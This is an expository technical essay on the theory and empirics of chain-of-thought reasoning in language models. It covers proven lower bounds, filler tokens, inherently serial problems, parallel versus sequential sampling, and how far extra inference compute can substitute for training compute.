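Most results about chains of thought give a sufficient length. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few lower bounds are known. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved several in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, for transformers whose attention heads each look at a single position. The lengths in the table omit constant factors.

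| Task | The chain needs at least | A chain of this length is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of *N* bits | *N* | *N* |
| Multiplying two *N*-bit numbers | *N*, for the middle bit alone | *N* log *N*, for the whole product |
| Median of *N* numbers | *N* | *N* |
| Finding a path in a graph with *E* one-way links and *V* points | *E* log *V* | *E* log *V* |

Proving the bound for parity takes more than the fact that every bit matters and each head attends to only one position. The same is true of the AND of *N* bits, yet a single head can compute AND without any chain by attending to a zero if there is one, because the position it attends to can depend on the entire input.

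The proof therefore fixes some of the input bits so that the heads cannot use the rest. To outline the argument, suppose a model with *L* layers and *H* heads per layer computes parity by writing *T* tokens.

1. Choose some input bits and fix their values so that they attract the heads' attention. Amiri and colleagues proved that this is possible while leaving a share *C* of the bits open, say 90%. Each vector computed over the input then depends on at most *c* open bits, where *c* does not grow with *N*.
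2. When the model writes a token, its heads look at no more than *HL* positions. Fixing the open bits on which those positions depend, at most *cHL* of them, determines the token.
3. Doing this for every token in the chain fixes at most *cHLT* further bits and determines the answer.
4. If *cHLT* is smaller than *CN*, at least one bit is still open. Flipping it changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model is wrong in one of the two cases.

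The chain therefore needs at least *CN*/(*cHL*) tokens, which grows in proportion to *N*. The argument uses no complexity conjecture.

These bounds don't carry over to real models, which use soft attention. Parity, multiplication and the median are all in TC0, and some soft-attention transformers compute parity without any chain. The bounds also cover the worst input of each length, not the average one. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some other kind of transformer could learn to solve these tasks with a chain much shorter than the input.

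Their experiments suggest that ordinary training needs long chains. For parity on up to 500 bits, the model succeeded as long as the chain kept about one step in three. For the median, removing every other step caused some failures. On random graphs with 5 to 35 points, accuracy was perfect with the full chain and at chance level without one, except on very small graphs. The chains of two commercial reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, also grew at least in proportion to the input. These results don't rule out that a kind of chain nobody has tried could be shorter.

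For a single soft-attention layer that composes many functions in sequence, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* gives a lower bound on the number of chain-of-thought tokens, which must grow at least as fast as the square root of *n*/*W*. Here *n* is the number of entries in each function's table, and *W* is the measure of layer size from the previous section, about two million in the example there. At that size, the tables would need more than two million entries before the bound required even one token.

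### Blank tokens add width

A model also does more computation if its prompt contains meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. It runs all its layers at each dot and can use the results when it answers. But the dots are known in advance, so they can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom one, and the model can process them all in parallel. They therefore don't increase the number of layers that must run one after another.

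In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found tasks on which this extra width helps. In one task, 3SUM, the model sees a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. The strings 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because both columns add up to 10. Checking every triple in a list of *n* strings takes about *n*³ operations. With *n*² dots, the model can use each dot to add up one pair and then, in the next layer, look for a third string that completes it. At the final position, the model only has to check whether there was a match at any dot.

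"Let's Think Dot by Dot" reports results for a four-layer model with 34 million parameters, trained on 10 million examples. On lists of 12 strings, the model reached 100% accuracy with filler dots and 66% without, which is close to guessing. On a second task, matching pairs of disguised numbers, it scored 95.1% with a chain of thought, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%.

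*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that a fixed-depth transformer with a polynomial number of blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. With *n*ᵏ tokens, the model can assign one token to each way of choosing *k* positions in the text, which is enough to evaluate any formula that refers to *k* positions at a time, such as "there are three strings that add up to zero". The proof again assumes averaging hard attention. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that the type of attention and the model's width hardly matter, but that constant precision reduces the class of solvable problems to AC0.

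Under the usual conjectures, no polynomial number of blank tokens can replace a chain of thought of linear length for composing permutations. Merrill and Sabharwal show that blank tokens become much more useful if the model also loops its layers. If the number of loops can grow as a power of log *n*, a model with both solves exactly the problems in NC, without writing out any intermediate steps.

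In Amiri and colleagues' hard-attention model, a written chain of thought provably needs fewer tokens than filler dots, even for parity. The written chain needs about *N* tokens, while the number of dots must grow faster than any polynomial. Larger language models do gain from filler on some tasks, though *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found modest gains for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

### What a model can express and what it learns

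The dot experiments also show that whether a model learns to use dots can depend heavily on its training data. When Pfau and colleagues trained on lists of 14 strings with dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, the same as without dots, even though parameters exist that would let the model use them. Training succeeded when half of the examples contained a written chain listing the sums of all pairs, which the model can compute in parallel over the dots. Chains in which each step depended on earlier results did not help the model use dots. Ordinary human reasoning is mostly sequential in this way, so human text gives a model few examples of computation that it could learn to do over filler tokens.

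Parity shows the same gap between what a model can express and what it learns. It is in TC0, but transformers rarely learn it for long inputs unless they write a chain. Hahn and Rofin (2024) explained this with a function's average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. Parity of *N* bits has an average sensitivity of *N*. They proved that a transformer can compute such a sensitive function only if its parameters are so finely tuned that a small change ruins the result, and training seldom finds such parameters. A chain of running parities largely avoids the problem because each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit.

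Intermediate steps in the training data provably help a model learn secret parities. In this task, the model must learn from examples whether the number of ones at a hidden set of positions is odd. With 100 positions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets. A guess that is wrong about even one position agrees with the truth on exactly half of all inputs, no better than a random guess, so training gets no signal when a guess is close. If the examples also show the running parity after each hidden position, the model can find the positions one at a time, with at most 100 candidates for each. Amiri and colleagues credit proofs of this benefit to Wies and colleagues (2022) and Kim and Suzuki (2024), among others. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) concerns whether what a model learns this way also works on longer problems.

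In the secret-parity example, someone has to supply correct intermediate steps. A model that learns only from whether its final answer was right has to find useful steps itself, and the expressivity theorems don't establish how often it will succeed.

### Chains of thought on standard benchmarks

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested whether ordinary benchmarks show the pattern that the theory suggests. The study ran three open models from 2024 on five benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HumanEval (short Python programs). It used 800 questions from each benchmark except HumanEval, for which it used all 164.

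In one condition the models had to answer directly, with a limit of 32 tokens for most benchmarks, 64 for MATH and 256 for HumanEval. In the other they could write up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without a chain of thought and then with one.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
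| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

The chain of thought made a huge difference in mathematics and almost none on questions that mostly test knowledge. Kurtulush had predicted, in a plan registered before most of the data came in, that chains would lower scores on MMLU, but they didn't.

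In mathematics, a chain of thought raised accuracy more on problems with more steps. On MATH problems with one equation, the largest model scored 45.5% without a chain and 88.3% with one. On problems with seven or more equations, it scored 15.4% without a chain and 82.7% with one. Memorised answers don't explain the gain, since it stayed between 59 and 66 points on a version of GSM8K with changed names and numbers.

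The "hurts" in the title is based on a single result, the 7B model's drop on HumanEval, and the HumanEval figures may be unreliable. Without a chain, the 7B model beat the 32B model from the same family by 12 points, which suggests that something other than reasoning ability affected the scores. The HumanEval figures for the 32B model without a chain also average about 16% in the paper's breakdown by depth, but the main table gives 62.2%. The breakdowns for GSM8K and MATH match their totals.

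The link to complexity theory is loose as well. Kurtulush labels GSM8K and MATH "P-complete", but that term applies to problems whose inputs grow without limit, and a GSM8K question takes two to eight steps. A model with 28 to 64 layers in principle has enough depth for that many steps. The low scores without a chain of thought therefore probably reflect what these models learned to do in a few passes, and the TC0 bound doesn't explain them. The number of equations is also only a rough measure of depth, because problems with more equations tend to be harder in other ways.

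The models with a chain also had far more computation, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of this from the effect of writing down intermediate results. A third condition with blank tokens in place of the chain would have helped, because blank tokens add computation without adding serial depth.

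## Which problems need steps in sequence, and which can be solved in parallel?

A problem is inherently serial if solving it takes many steps in sequence, however many processors work on it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important problems in reasoning, decision making and physical simulation are inherently serial, and that progress on them requires more sequential computation, not just more parallel computation.

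By the paper's definition, a problem is parallel if it lies in NC (which the paper calls TC), so the number of parallel rounds it needs is bounded by a fixed power of log *n*. Otherwise it is inherently serial. For an input of a million symbols, log₂ *n* is about 20, so a parallel method might take 20 rounds (log₂ *n*) or 400 (its square), while going through the input one symbol at a time takes a million steps.

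Composing permutations and finding a path through a graph can both be solved in parallel, but under the usual conjectures, no fixed-depth transformer can do either in a single pass for all input lengths. So a problem can require more depth than one forward pass provides without being inherently serial.

The definition also relies on a conjecture. If NC turned out to equal P, no problem in P would be inherently serial.

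### P-completeness and planning

The circuit value problem is the standard example of a problem that seems hard to parallelize. The input is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a value for each input bit, and the task is to determine whether the circuit outputs 1. An ordinary computer solves this easily by evaluating the gates in order.

The circuit value problem is P-complete, which means that it is in P and that a machine with logarithmic memory can translate every other problem in P into it. The translation writes out a computer's run as a circuit, in which each layer computes the contents of the memory after one step from the contents before it. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore also provide one for every other problem in P.

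The pairwise merging that worked for permutations fails for circuits. Merging two neighbouring permutations gives a single permutation no bigger than either. Neighbouring blocks of a circuit can also be merged, but the values entering the merged block are unknown until the earlier gates have run, so a table summarising the block needs a row for every combination of those values. If 40 wires enter the block, the table has 2⁴⁰ rows, about a trillion.

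P-complete problems may still allow large parallel speedups. The square root of *n* grows faster than any power of log *n*, so even if NC and P differ, a P-complete problem that takes a million sequential steps might be solvable in a thousand parallel rounds.

In a Markov decision process, a standard planning problem, an agent chooses actions to earn the highest expected reward, and each action moves it to one of several possible states with known probabilities. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this problem is P-complete when the input lists all the states. They also found fast parallel methods for the case where every action has only one possible outcome, which amounts to finding the best path through a graph. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the P-completeness result to suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within a single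 forward pass.

### A game that no parallel player can play well

Liu and colleagues prove their theorem about sequential decisions by constructing a game. The agent sees two circuits made of AND and OR gates. One is a simple chain of *k* gates that all output 1, and the other can be any circuit with alternating AND and OR gates. When the agent picks a gate from one circuit, the other disappears. The agent may then pick more gates from the remaining circuit, one per turn. At the end it earns a reward equal to the depth of the deepest gate it picked, or nothing if any of those gates outputs 0.

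To play well, the agent has to judge before its first move whether the unfamiliar circuit has a gate deeper than *k* that outputs 1. Someone could run the game in parallel against chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more gates, and see at which length the agent starts to prefer the chain. If the agent is nearly optimal, that length gives the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1, to within a constant factor.

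But Kirousis and Spirakis proved in 1988 that estimating this depth is P-complete, even to within a constant factor. So unless NC equals P, for any parallel decision rule and any percentage, however small, there is a version of the game in which the rule earns less than that percentage of the best possible reward.

Liu and colleagues describe several ways around the theorem. A long sequential training run might produce a good rule that is quick to apply. An agent can also simulate its options step by step before it acts, which makes the agent serial. And in some applications, terrible results are acceptable if they are rare.

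### How strong is the case for each problem?

Liu and colleagues identify four inherently serial problems: cellular automata, many-body mechanics, sequential decisions and mathematical question answering. They add that even when a problem is serial in the worst case, a parallel method may solve most of the instances that come up in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. However, the game shows that approximation doesn't always help.

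The case is strongest for cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. In Rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting a cell after *n* steps under Rule 110 is P-complete. But other rules are easy to predict. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, so its value after *n* steps is the parity of certain starting cells, which a parallel method can compute directly.

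For many-body mechanics, the argument is that moving objects can act as a computer. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 how to build logic gates out of billiard balls that bounce off each other and walls. Predicting where the balls end up is then as hard as predicting what the computer outputs. The argument is convincing for the worst case, but it requires very carefully placed balls. An astronomer can compute where a single planet will be in a thousand years without simulating the time in between, and someone who studies a gas usually wants its pressure and temperature, not the position of every molecule.

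The theorems on sequential decisions are sound, but they concern worst cases, and the evidence about ordinary tasks is indirect. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that when a Gemini model solved a planning problem, it wrote about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan. The paper cites this as support for the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. The figure suggests that the model worked through the plan step by step, but a model could also do that on a problem that can be solved in parallel, so the figure doesn't show that the steps were necessary.

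The case for needing steps in sequence is weakest for mathematical question answering. Liu and colleagues argue that a school word problem is a graph of quantities, each computed from earlier ones, so solving it resembles the circuit value problem with arithmetic in place of logic. But such problems take only a few steps. If each quantity feeds into only one other, the graph is a tree, and parallel methods can evaluate a tree of *n* quantities in about log *n* rounds. In harder mathematics, much of the work is searching for the right approach. Liu and colleagues themselves say that for problems beyond P, the exponential amount of computation matters more than how much of it is sequential.

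### Twenty pointers

The same question comes up whenever someone has a fixed number of tokens to spend. A model can write one long chain of thought or many short ones, and there are two common ways to combine separate attempts:

- **Majority voting** takes the final answer that occurs most often. It helps when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.
- **Best-of-*n*** generates *n* answers and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. The scorer can be another model, a set of tests or a proof checker. One correct attempt is enough, but only if the scorer recognises it.

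Suppose a file contains 20 rows of four boxes. A starting pointer leads to one box in the first row, that box holds a pointer to one box in the second row, and so on. The task is to name the whole path. Following the pointers in order takes 20 look-ups. A model that guesses a box in each row has a 1 in 4²⁰ chance of naming the right path, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion.

A model could also follow some of the pointers and guess the rest. The table assumes a perfect checker that stops the search at the first correct path.

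| Pointers followed in each attempt | Attempts needed on average | Boxes written in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 19 | 4 | 80 |
| 15 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | about 21 million |
| 0 | about 1.1 trillion | about 22 trillion |

Following 15 pointers instead of 20 makes the search require about a thousand times more computation. Majority voting wouldn't help, because the right path is no more common among the guesses than any wrong one.

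Yet following pointers is a parallel problem by Liu and colleagues' definition. Each row is a small table, and processors can merge neighbouring tables in pairs, which takes five rounds for 20 pointers. Independent attempts do badly because they can't use each other's results. One long chain can therefore have an advantage over many short ones even on problems that aren't inherently serial.

### When one long chain beats many short ones

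*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves this kind of advantage for graphs. Each graph consists of two separate, identical parts. The model receives a starting point and two possible destinations, one in each part, and has to decide which one can be reached from the starting point, so guessing is right half the time.

One chain of polynomial length solves the task. But a majority vote over polynomially many constant-length chains does hardly better than guessing, unless TC0 contains all of L, because constant-depth circuits can run all the short chains in parallel and count the votes, so the whole procedure stays within TC0.

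For longer chains, the paper assumes that each step can look up the neighbours of only one point. If each part of the graph is a single path of length *L*, *L* − 1 look-ups are enough. With (*L* − 2)/2 or fewer, the model's accuracy is exactly 50%, however many votes it collects.

Another result concerns "bridge graphs", where the route passes *d* junctions, each with a short way of length *l* and a long way of length 2*l*. A model with no look-ahead needs about 1.5*ld* look-ups on average. A single chain with slightly more than 2*ld* look-ups almost always succeeds when *d* is large, but if each chain has slightly fewer than 1.5*ld*, voting needs a number of chains that grows exponentially with *d*. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the look-up assumption holds for transformers.

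Their experiments fit it well, however. They trained small four-layer transformers on bridge graphs with dead ends added. Models trained to write out a full search, including wrong turns, solved the largest graphs perfectly, while those trained to write only the shortest path did about as well as choosing branches at random, which would find the shortest path through the largest graphs once in 768 tries. For the search model, one longer chain beat several shorter ones at every total token budget. Three language models with 32 billion parameters needed roughly a thousand tokens in one chain before they did better than guessing. Once the chains were long enough, extra attempts became a more efficient way to improve than longer chains.

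Learning from failed attempts can also take far fewer attempts than starting afresh each time. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) shows that this depends on which mistakes the model finds. In the pointer example, if the model learns after each failed attempt which pointer it got wrong first, it finds the path within 61 attempts, because it can make at most three wrong choices per row. If it notices only mistakes in the second half of the path, its chance of getting the first pointer right doesn't improve for at least the first thousand attempts. In the paper's general theorem, reliably finding the earliest mistake reduces the number of attempts from exponential in the number of steps to polynomial.

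### Experiments on mathematics and programming

Longer chains also did better in several experiments with equal token budgets. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) found that majority voting was almost always worse than a longer chain of thought on mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues cite this as evidence that mathematics is serial, but it shows only that longer chains beat one parallel method. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for a task in which a model must carry out many simple steps without losing track. Voting improved Gemma 3's performance only slightly, and much less than a chain of thought of the same length did.

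In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write a program, check it and revise it. They then compared repeated revision with separate attempts, ranked by the model's own checks, on 456 hard programming problems. With about 160,000 tokens per problem, revision solved about 49% of the problems and separate attempts solved about 45%. Revision stopped helping after about 500,000 tokens, when it had solved about 55%. Running 16 revision chains in parallel raised this to 61%, but used 7.6 million tokens per problem.

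Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) got the opposite result with models that had no special training in revision. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, independent attempts beat successive revisions on both competition mathematics and programming. Longer prompts did not explain the gap, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left accuracy unchanged. Voting among the independent answers did not explain it either, because the gap remained when the researchers also took a vote among the successive answers.

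The main cause seems to be that the models explored too little after seeing an earlier answer. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave the wrong answer 147 twice in a row with almost the same reasoning. But Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of answers, not equal numbers of tokens, and the models wrote much less when revising. Part of the advantage of independent attempts may therefore come from the extra computation.

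*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares revision with parallel attempts under the same token limit, four times the allowance for a single answer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 mathematics problems with one answer, 48 when it criticised and revised its answer, and 52 when it wrote three independent answers and then picked one. This favours parallel attempts, but only by four problems, and they cost 17.6 cents per problem against 9.6 cents for revision, because revision often stopped well before the limit.

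The same study shows how much the method of choosing among attempts matters. Five models each made three attempts at 100 programming problems. When the models judged their own attempts, they picked a correct program in 376 of 500 cases. Choosing from the same programs by the number of public test examples passed raised this to 453. When self-judging did worse than a single answer, it was mostly because the model failed to return a usable choice.

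### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as web search or a file editor. A team of agents can divide the work instead of repeating it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of teams in 260 configurations, with the same amount of computation for single agents and teams.

A team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher, in relative terms, than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a game that requires planning a sequence of dependent steps. Kim and colleagues explain that teams have to split a fixed token budget and compress what they know into messages, so each agent has less room to reason and less information to work with.

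Teams of agents can be slower than one agent even on tasks that look easy to divide. *SquidAgent* (2026) attributes this partly to each agent having to explore the task from scratch, while a single agent explores it once and can reuse what it has found. The plan for dividing the work also tends to miss dependencies, such as shared naming conventions and design decisions, which a single agent would settle as it went.

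## How far can longer reasoning replace a larger model?

On problems a model can already solve some of the time, longer reasoning can make up for roughly a tenfold cut in training compute. It can make up for a larger cut when a program can check each answer. It does little when the answer depends on a fact the model never learned.

A model performs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. A model with a trillion parameters that writes 2,000 tokens therefore uses about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and so does a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 20,000. But if the large model has 120 layers and the small one has 60, the large one can run up to 240,000 layer steps in sequence and the small one up to 1,200,000. For the same amount of arithmetic, the small model gets five times the serial depth but applies a tenth as many parameters to each token.

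This comparison leaves out several costs:

- Attention costs more as the text gets longer. If the small model's vectors hold 12,000 numbers and every layer uses plain attention, this adds about 14% to its FLOP over 20,000 tokens. Past about 70,000 tokens, attention costs more per token than everything else. For the large model's 2,000 tokens, it adds less than 1%.
- At 16 bits per number, the large model's parameters fill 2 terabytes of memory and the small model's 200 gigabytes, but the small model has to keep keys and values for ten times as many tokens.
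- The small model may take longer to answer, because its extra steps can't run in parallel.
- On the same training data, the large model costs ten times as much to train.

Many current models also use only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token, and the 2-FLOP rule applies to the smaller number.

### What a tenfold increase in training is worth

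*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports an early measurement from Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move, and then varied the size of the search on a 9 × 9 board from 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in search, until the search reached its minimum of a single position.

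Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily. Jones's explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network on every position it might meet. Choosing a single move also takes almost no compute compared with a training run, so for someone who plays only a few games, searching 15 times as much still uses less compute than training more.

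In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson compared five ways of trading training compute for inference compute, including chains of thought and repeated sampling. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique saves about a factor of ten in one kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than a factor of ten in the other. They expected combinations of techniques to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most. The exception was tasks whose answers can be checked easily and reliably, where they thought a millionfold increase in inference compute could replace a thousandfold increase in training compute.

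Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much people use the model. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, worked out how much extra inference a small model can afford before it costs as much in total as a model *M* times larger. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, three times as much as inference. Setting the two totals equal shows that the small model can multiply its inference compute by

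*M* + 3(*M* − 1) × (training tokens ÷ tokens processed in use).

Their experiments used a model about 14 times larger, for which the formula gives these values:

| Tokens processed in use, compared with training tokens | The small model can multiply its inference compute by |
|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 404 |
| Equally many | 53 |
| Ten times as many | about 18 |

Extra inference on the small model generally gave better results than the larger model when use was light and the small model could already sometimes answer the questions. The larger model tended to do better under heavy use or on the hardest questions.

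*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme case. Llama-3.2-3B, with a carefully tuned inference strategy, beat Llama-3.1-405B, a model 135 times larger, on two sets of competition mathematics problems. The larger model used an ordinary chain of thought, so the result shows only that a small model with a lot of extra computation can beat a large one without it on competition mathematics.

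A more recent estimate for language models is close to the one for Hex. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped models by training compute and compared their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To reach a score of 70%, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million inference tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. That is a factor of about 14. (The article gives 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but its token counts don't support this.)

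| Source | Setting | Increase in inference that replaces ten times the training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex on a 9 × 9 board | about 15 times the search | searches of 1 to 512 positions |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | five techniques | somewhat more than 10 times the compute | about one factor of ten per technique |
| Ruiloba Portilla | GPQA Diamond | about 14 times the tokens | from 10²⁵ down to 10²⁴ training FLOP |

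The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the last row counts tokens rather than FLOP. A model trained with less compute is usually smaller, and if it has a third of the parameters, generating 14 times the tokens takes only about five times the FLOP. The models in the two groups also differ in age and training method. I would trust these figures to within a factor of about three, and only for differences in training compute of one or two orders of magnitude.

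### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made long chains of thought a standard product feature. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes the successful chains more likely. In the announcement, OpenAI plotted accuracy on AIME problems against RL compute and, separately, against inference compute. Both lines were roughly straight on a logarithmic compute axis, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points.

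Accuracy rose more steeply with inference compute than with RL compute, however. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord read from the charts that 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, it takes 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Ord found a similar slope in the RL training curve of o1's successor, o3, whose accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

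For ordinary pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, Ord uses a round figure of 1,000 times more inference to match 100 times more training. He cites Jones among others, but Jones's rate is 15 times more inference for each tenfold increase in training, which gives only 225 times more inference for the same match.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the RL estimate rests on a few points taken from charts whose compute axes have no numbers. The slope also depends on the training algorithm. In one comparison at much smaller scale, a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of an older one. The 10,000-fold figure therefore describes OpenAI's early reasoning models and may be far too pessimistic for current ones.

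Ord also estimated how much of a reasoning model's improvement comes from writing more. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumes it was built on. He first measured how much better the reasoning model was at the same output length, then how much more it gained from reasoning chains up to 30 times as long.

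| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These shares show that most of the gain requires extra tokens on every answer. This doesn't mean RL contributed little, because RL taught the model to use such long chains.

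### What the newest models do with more tokens

Newer models often need fewer tokens for the same result. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

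The trend has continued. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra raised the success rate from 30.3% to 42.4% with substantially fewer output tokens.

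But token efficiency accounts for the smaller part of newer models' progress. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave successive Claude and GPT models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, and also used earlier data on hacking tasks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and solved them more reliably on five, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four. A larger budget would not have been enough for an older model to catch up, because it failed some tasks at every budget the researchers tried.

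Ord raised a related worry in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that agents are completing longer and longer tasks, but perhaps only because they spend more and more on each. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks* replies that a week of work naturally takes more computation than an hour of work, just as it takes a person more time. The useful measure is the ratio of the AI's cost to a human's cost for the same task. *AI's capability improvements* finds that this ratio has not increased across successive leading models, measured at the task length where each succeeds half the time. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, that length doubled about every three months.

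Token counts support the same conclusion. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1. At an exponent of 0.7, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five times as many tokens.

### Facts the model never learned

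A model builds its chain of thought from its prompt and its parameters, so the chain can't contain a fact that neither of them supplies. If a model never learned who won a village election in 1931, writing 20,000 tokens about the village won't reveal the winner. A majority vote over many attempts would only show which answer the model guesses most often. A search tool helps because it puts the missing fact into the prompt.

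This is probably why chains of thought barely raised scores on knowledge questions in Kurtulush's experiments. Kurtulush also cites Sprague and colleagues (2025), who reviewed more than 100 papers and found that 95% of the gain from chains of thought on MMLU came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

Larger models have more room for rare knowledge and skills. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found a critical size below which a model fails to learn rare, complex tasks however much data it is trained on, because common tasks use up its capacity. Longer reasoning can't fill such a gap unless the model can derive what is missing from what it has learned.

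### Errors that compound

If each step of a chain succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and every step has to be right, then a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With 99% reliability per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time and a chain of 1,000 steps almost never.

Self-correction changes the result dramatically, but only if the model rarely "corrects" steps that were right. The table assumes 99% reliability before any correction.

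| Behaviour | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The model never checks its steps | 37% | 0.004% |
| It repairs 90% of its mistakes | 90% | 37% |
| It repairs 90% of its mistakes and spoils 1% of its correct steps | 33% | 0.002% |

In the last row, checking does more harm than good, even though the model catches nine out of ten mistakes. Correct steps are so much more common than mistakes that even a low rate of false alarms outweighs the benefit.

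This also explains how accuracy can rise as a chain gets longer, which the formula *p*ⁿ alone would seem to rule out. In the formula, *n* counts only the steps the solution requires, so when a model spends extra tokens checking those steps or trying another method, *n* stays the same and *p* goes up.

Ord has applied the same idea to agents. In his model, as *Agent economics* (2026) summarises it, an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time completes two-hour tasks 25% of the time and four-hour tasks about 6% of the time. *On economics of A(S)I agents* describes a rival model that fits the data about equally well but gives very different predictions for the longest tasks, which have few measurements. Real errors also aren't independent. For example, a model that misreads the question may carry out every later step correctly and still get the wrong answer.

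### Answers that nobody can check

A reliable check stops errors from accumulating. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. If a program checks each step and the model repeats the ones that fail, the model needs about 1,010 steps on average. If the program can check only the final result, the model needs about 23,000 complete attempts on average. Without any check, one of the attempts may be correct, but there is no way to tell which.

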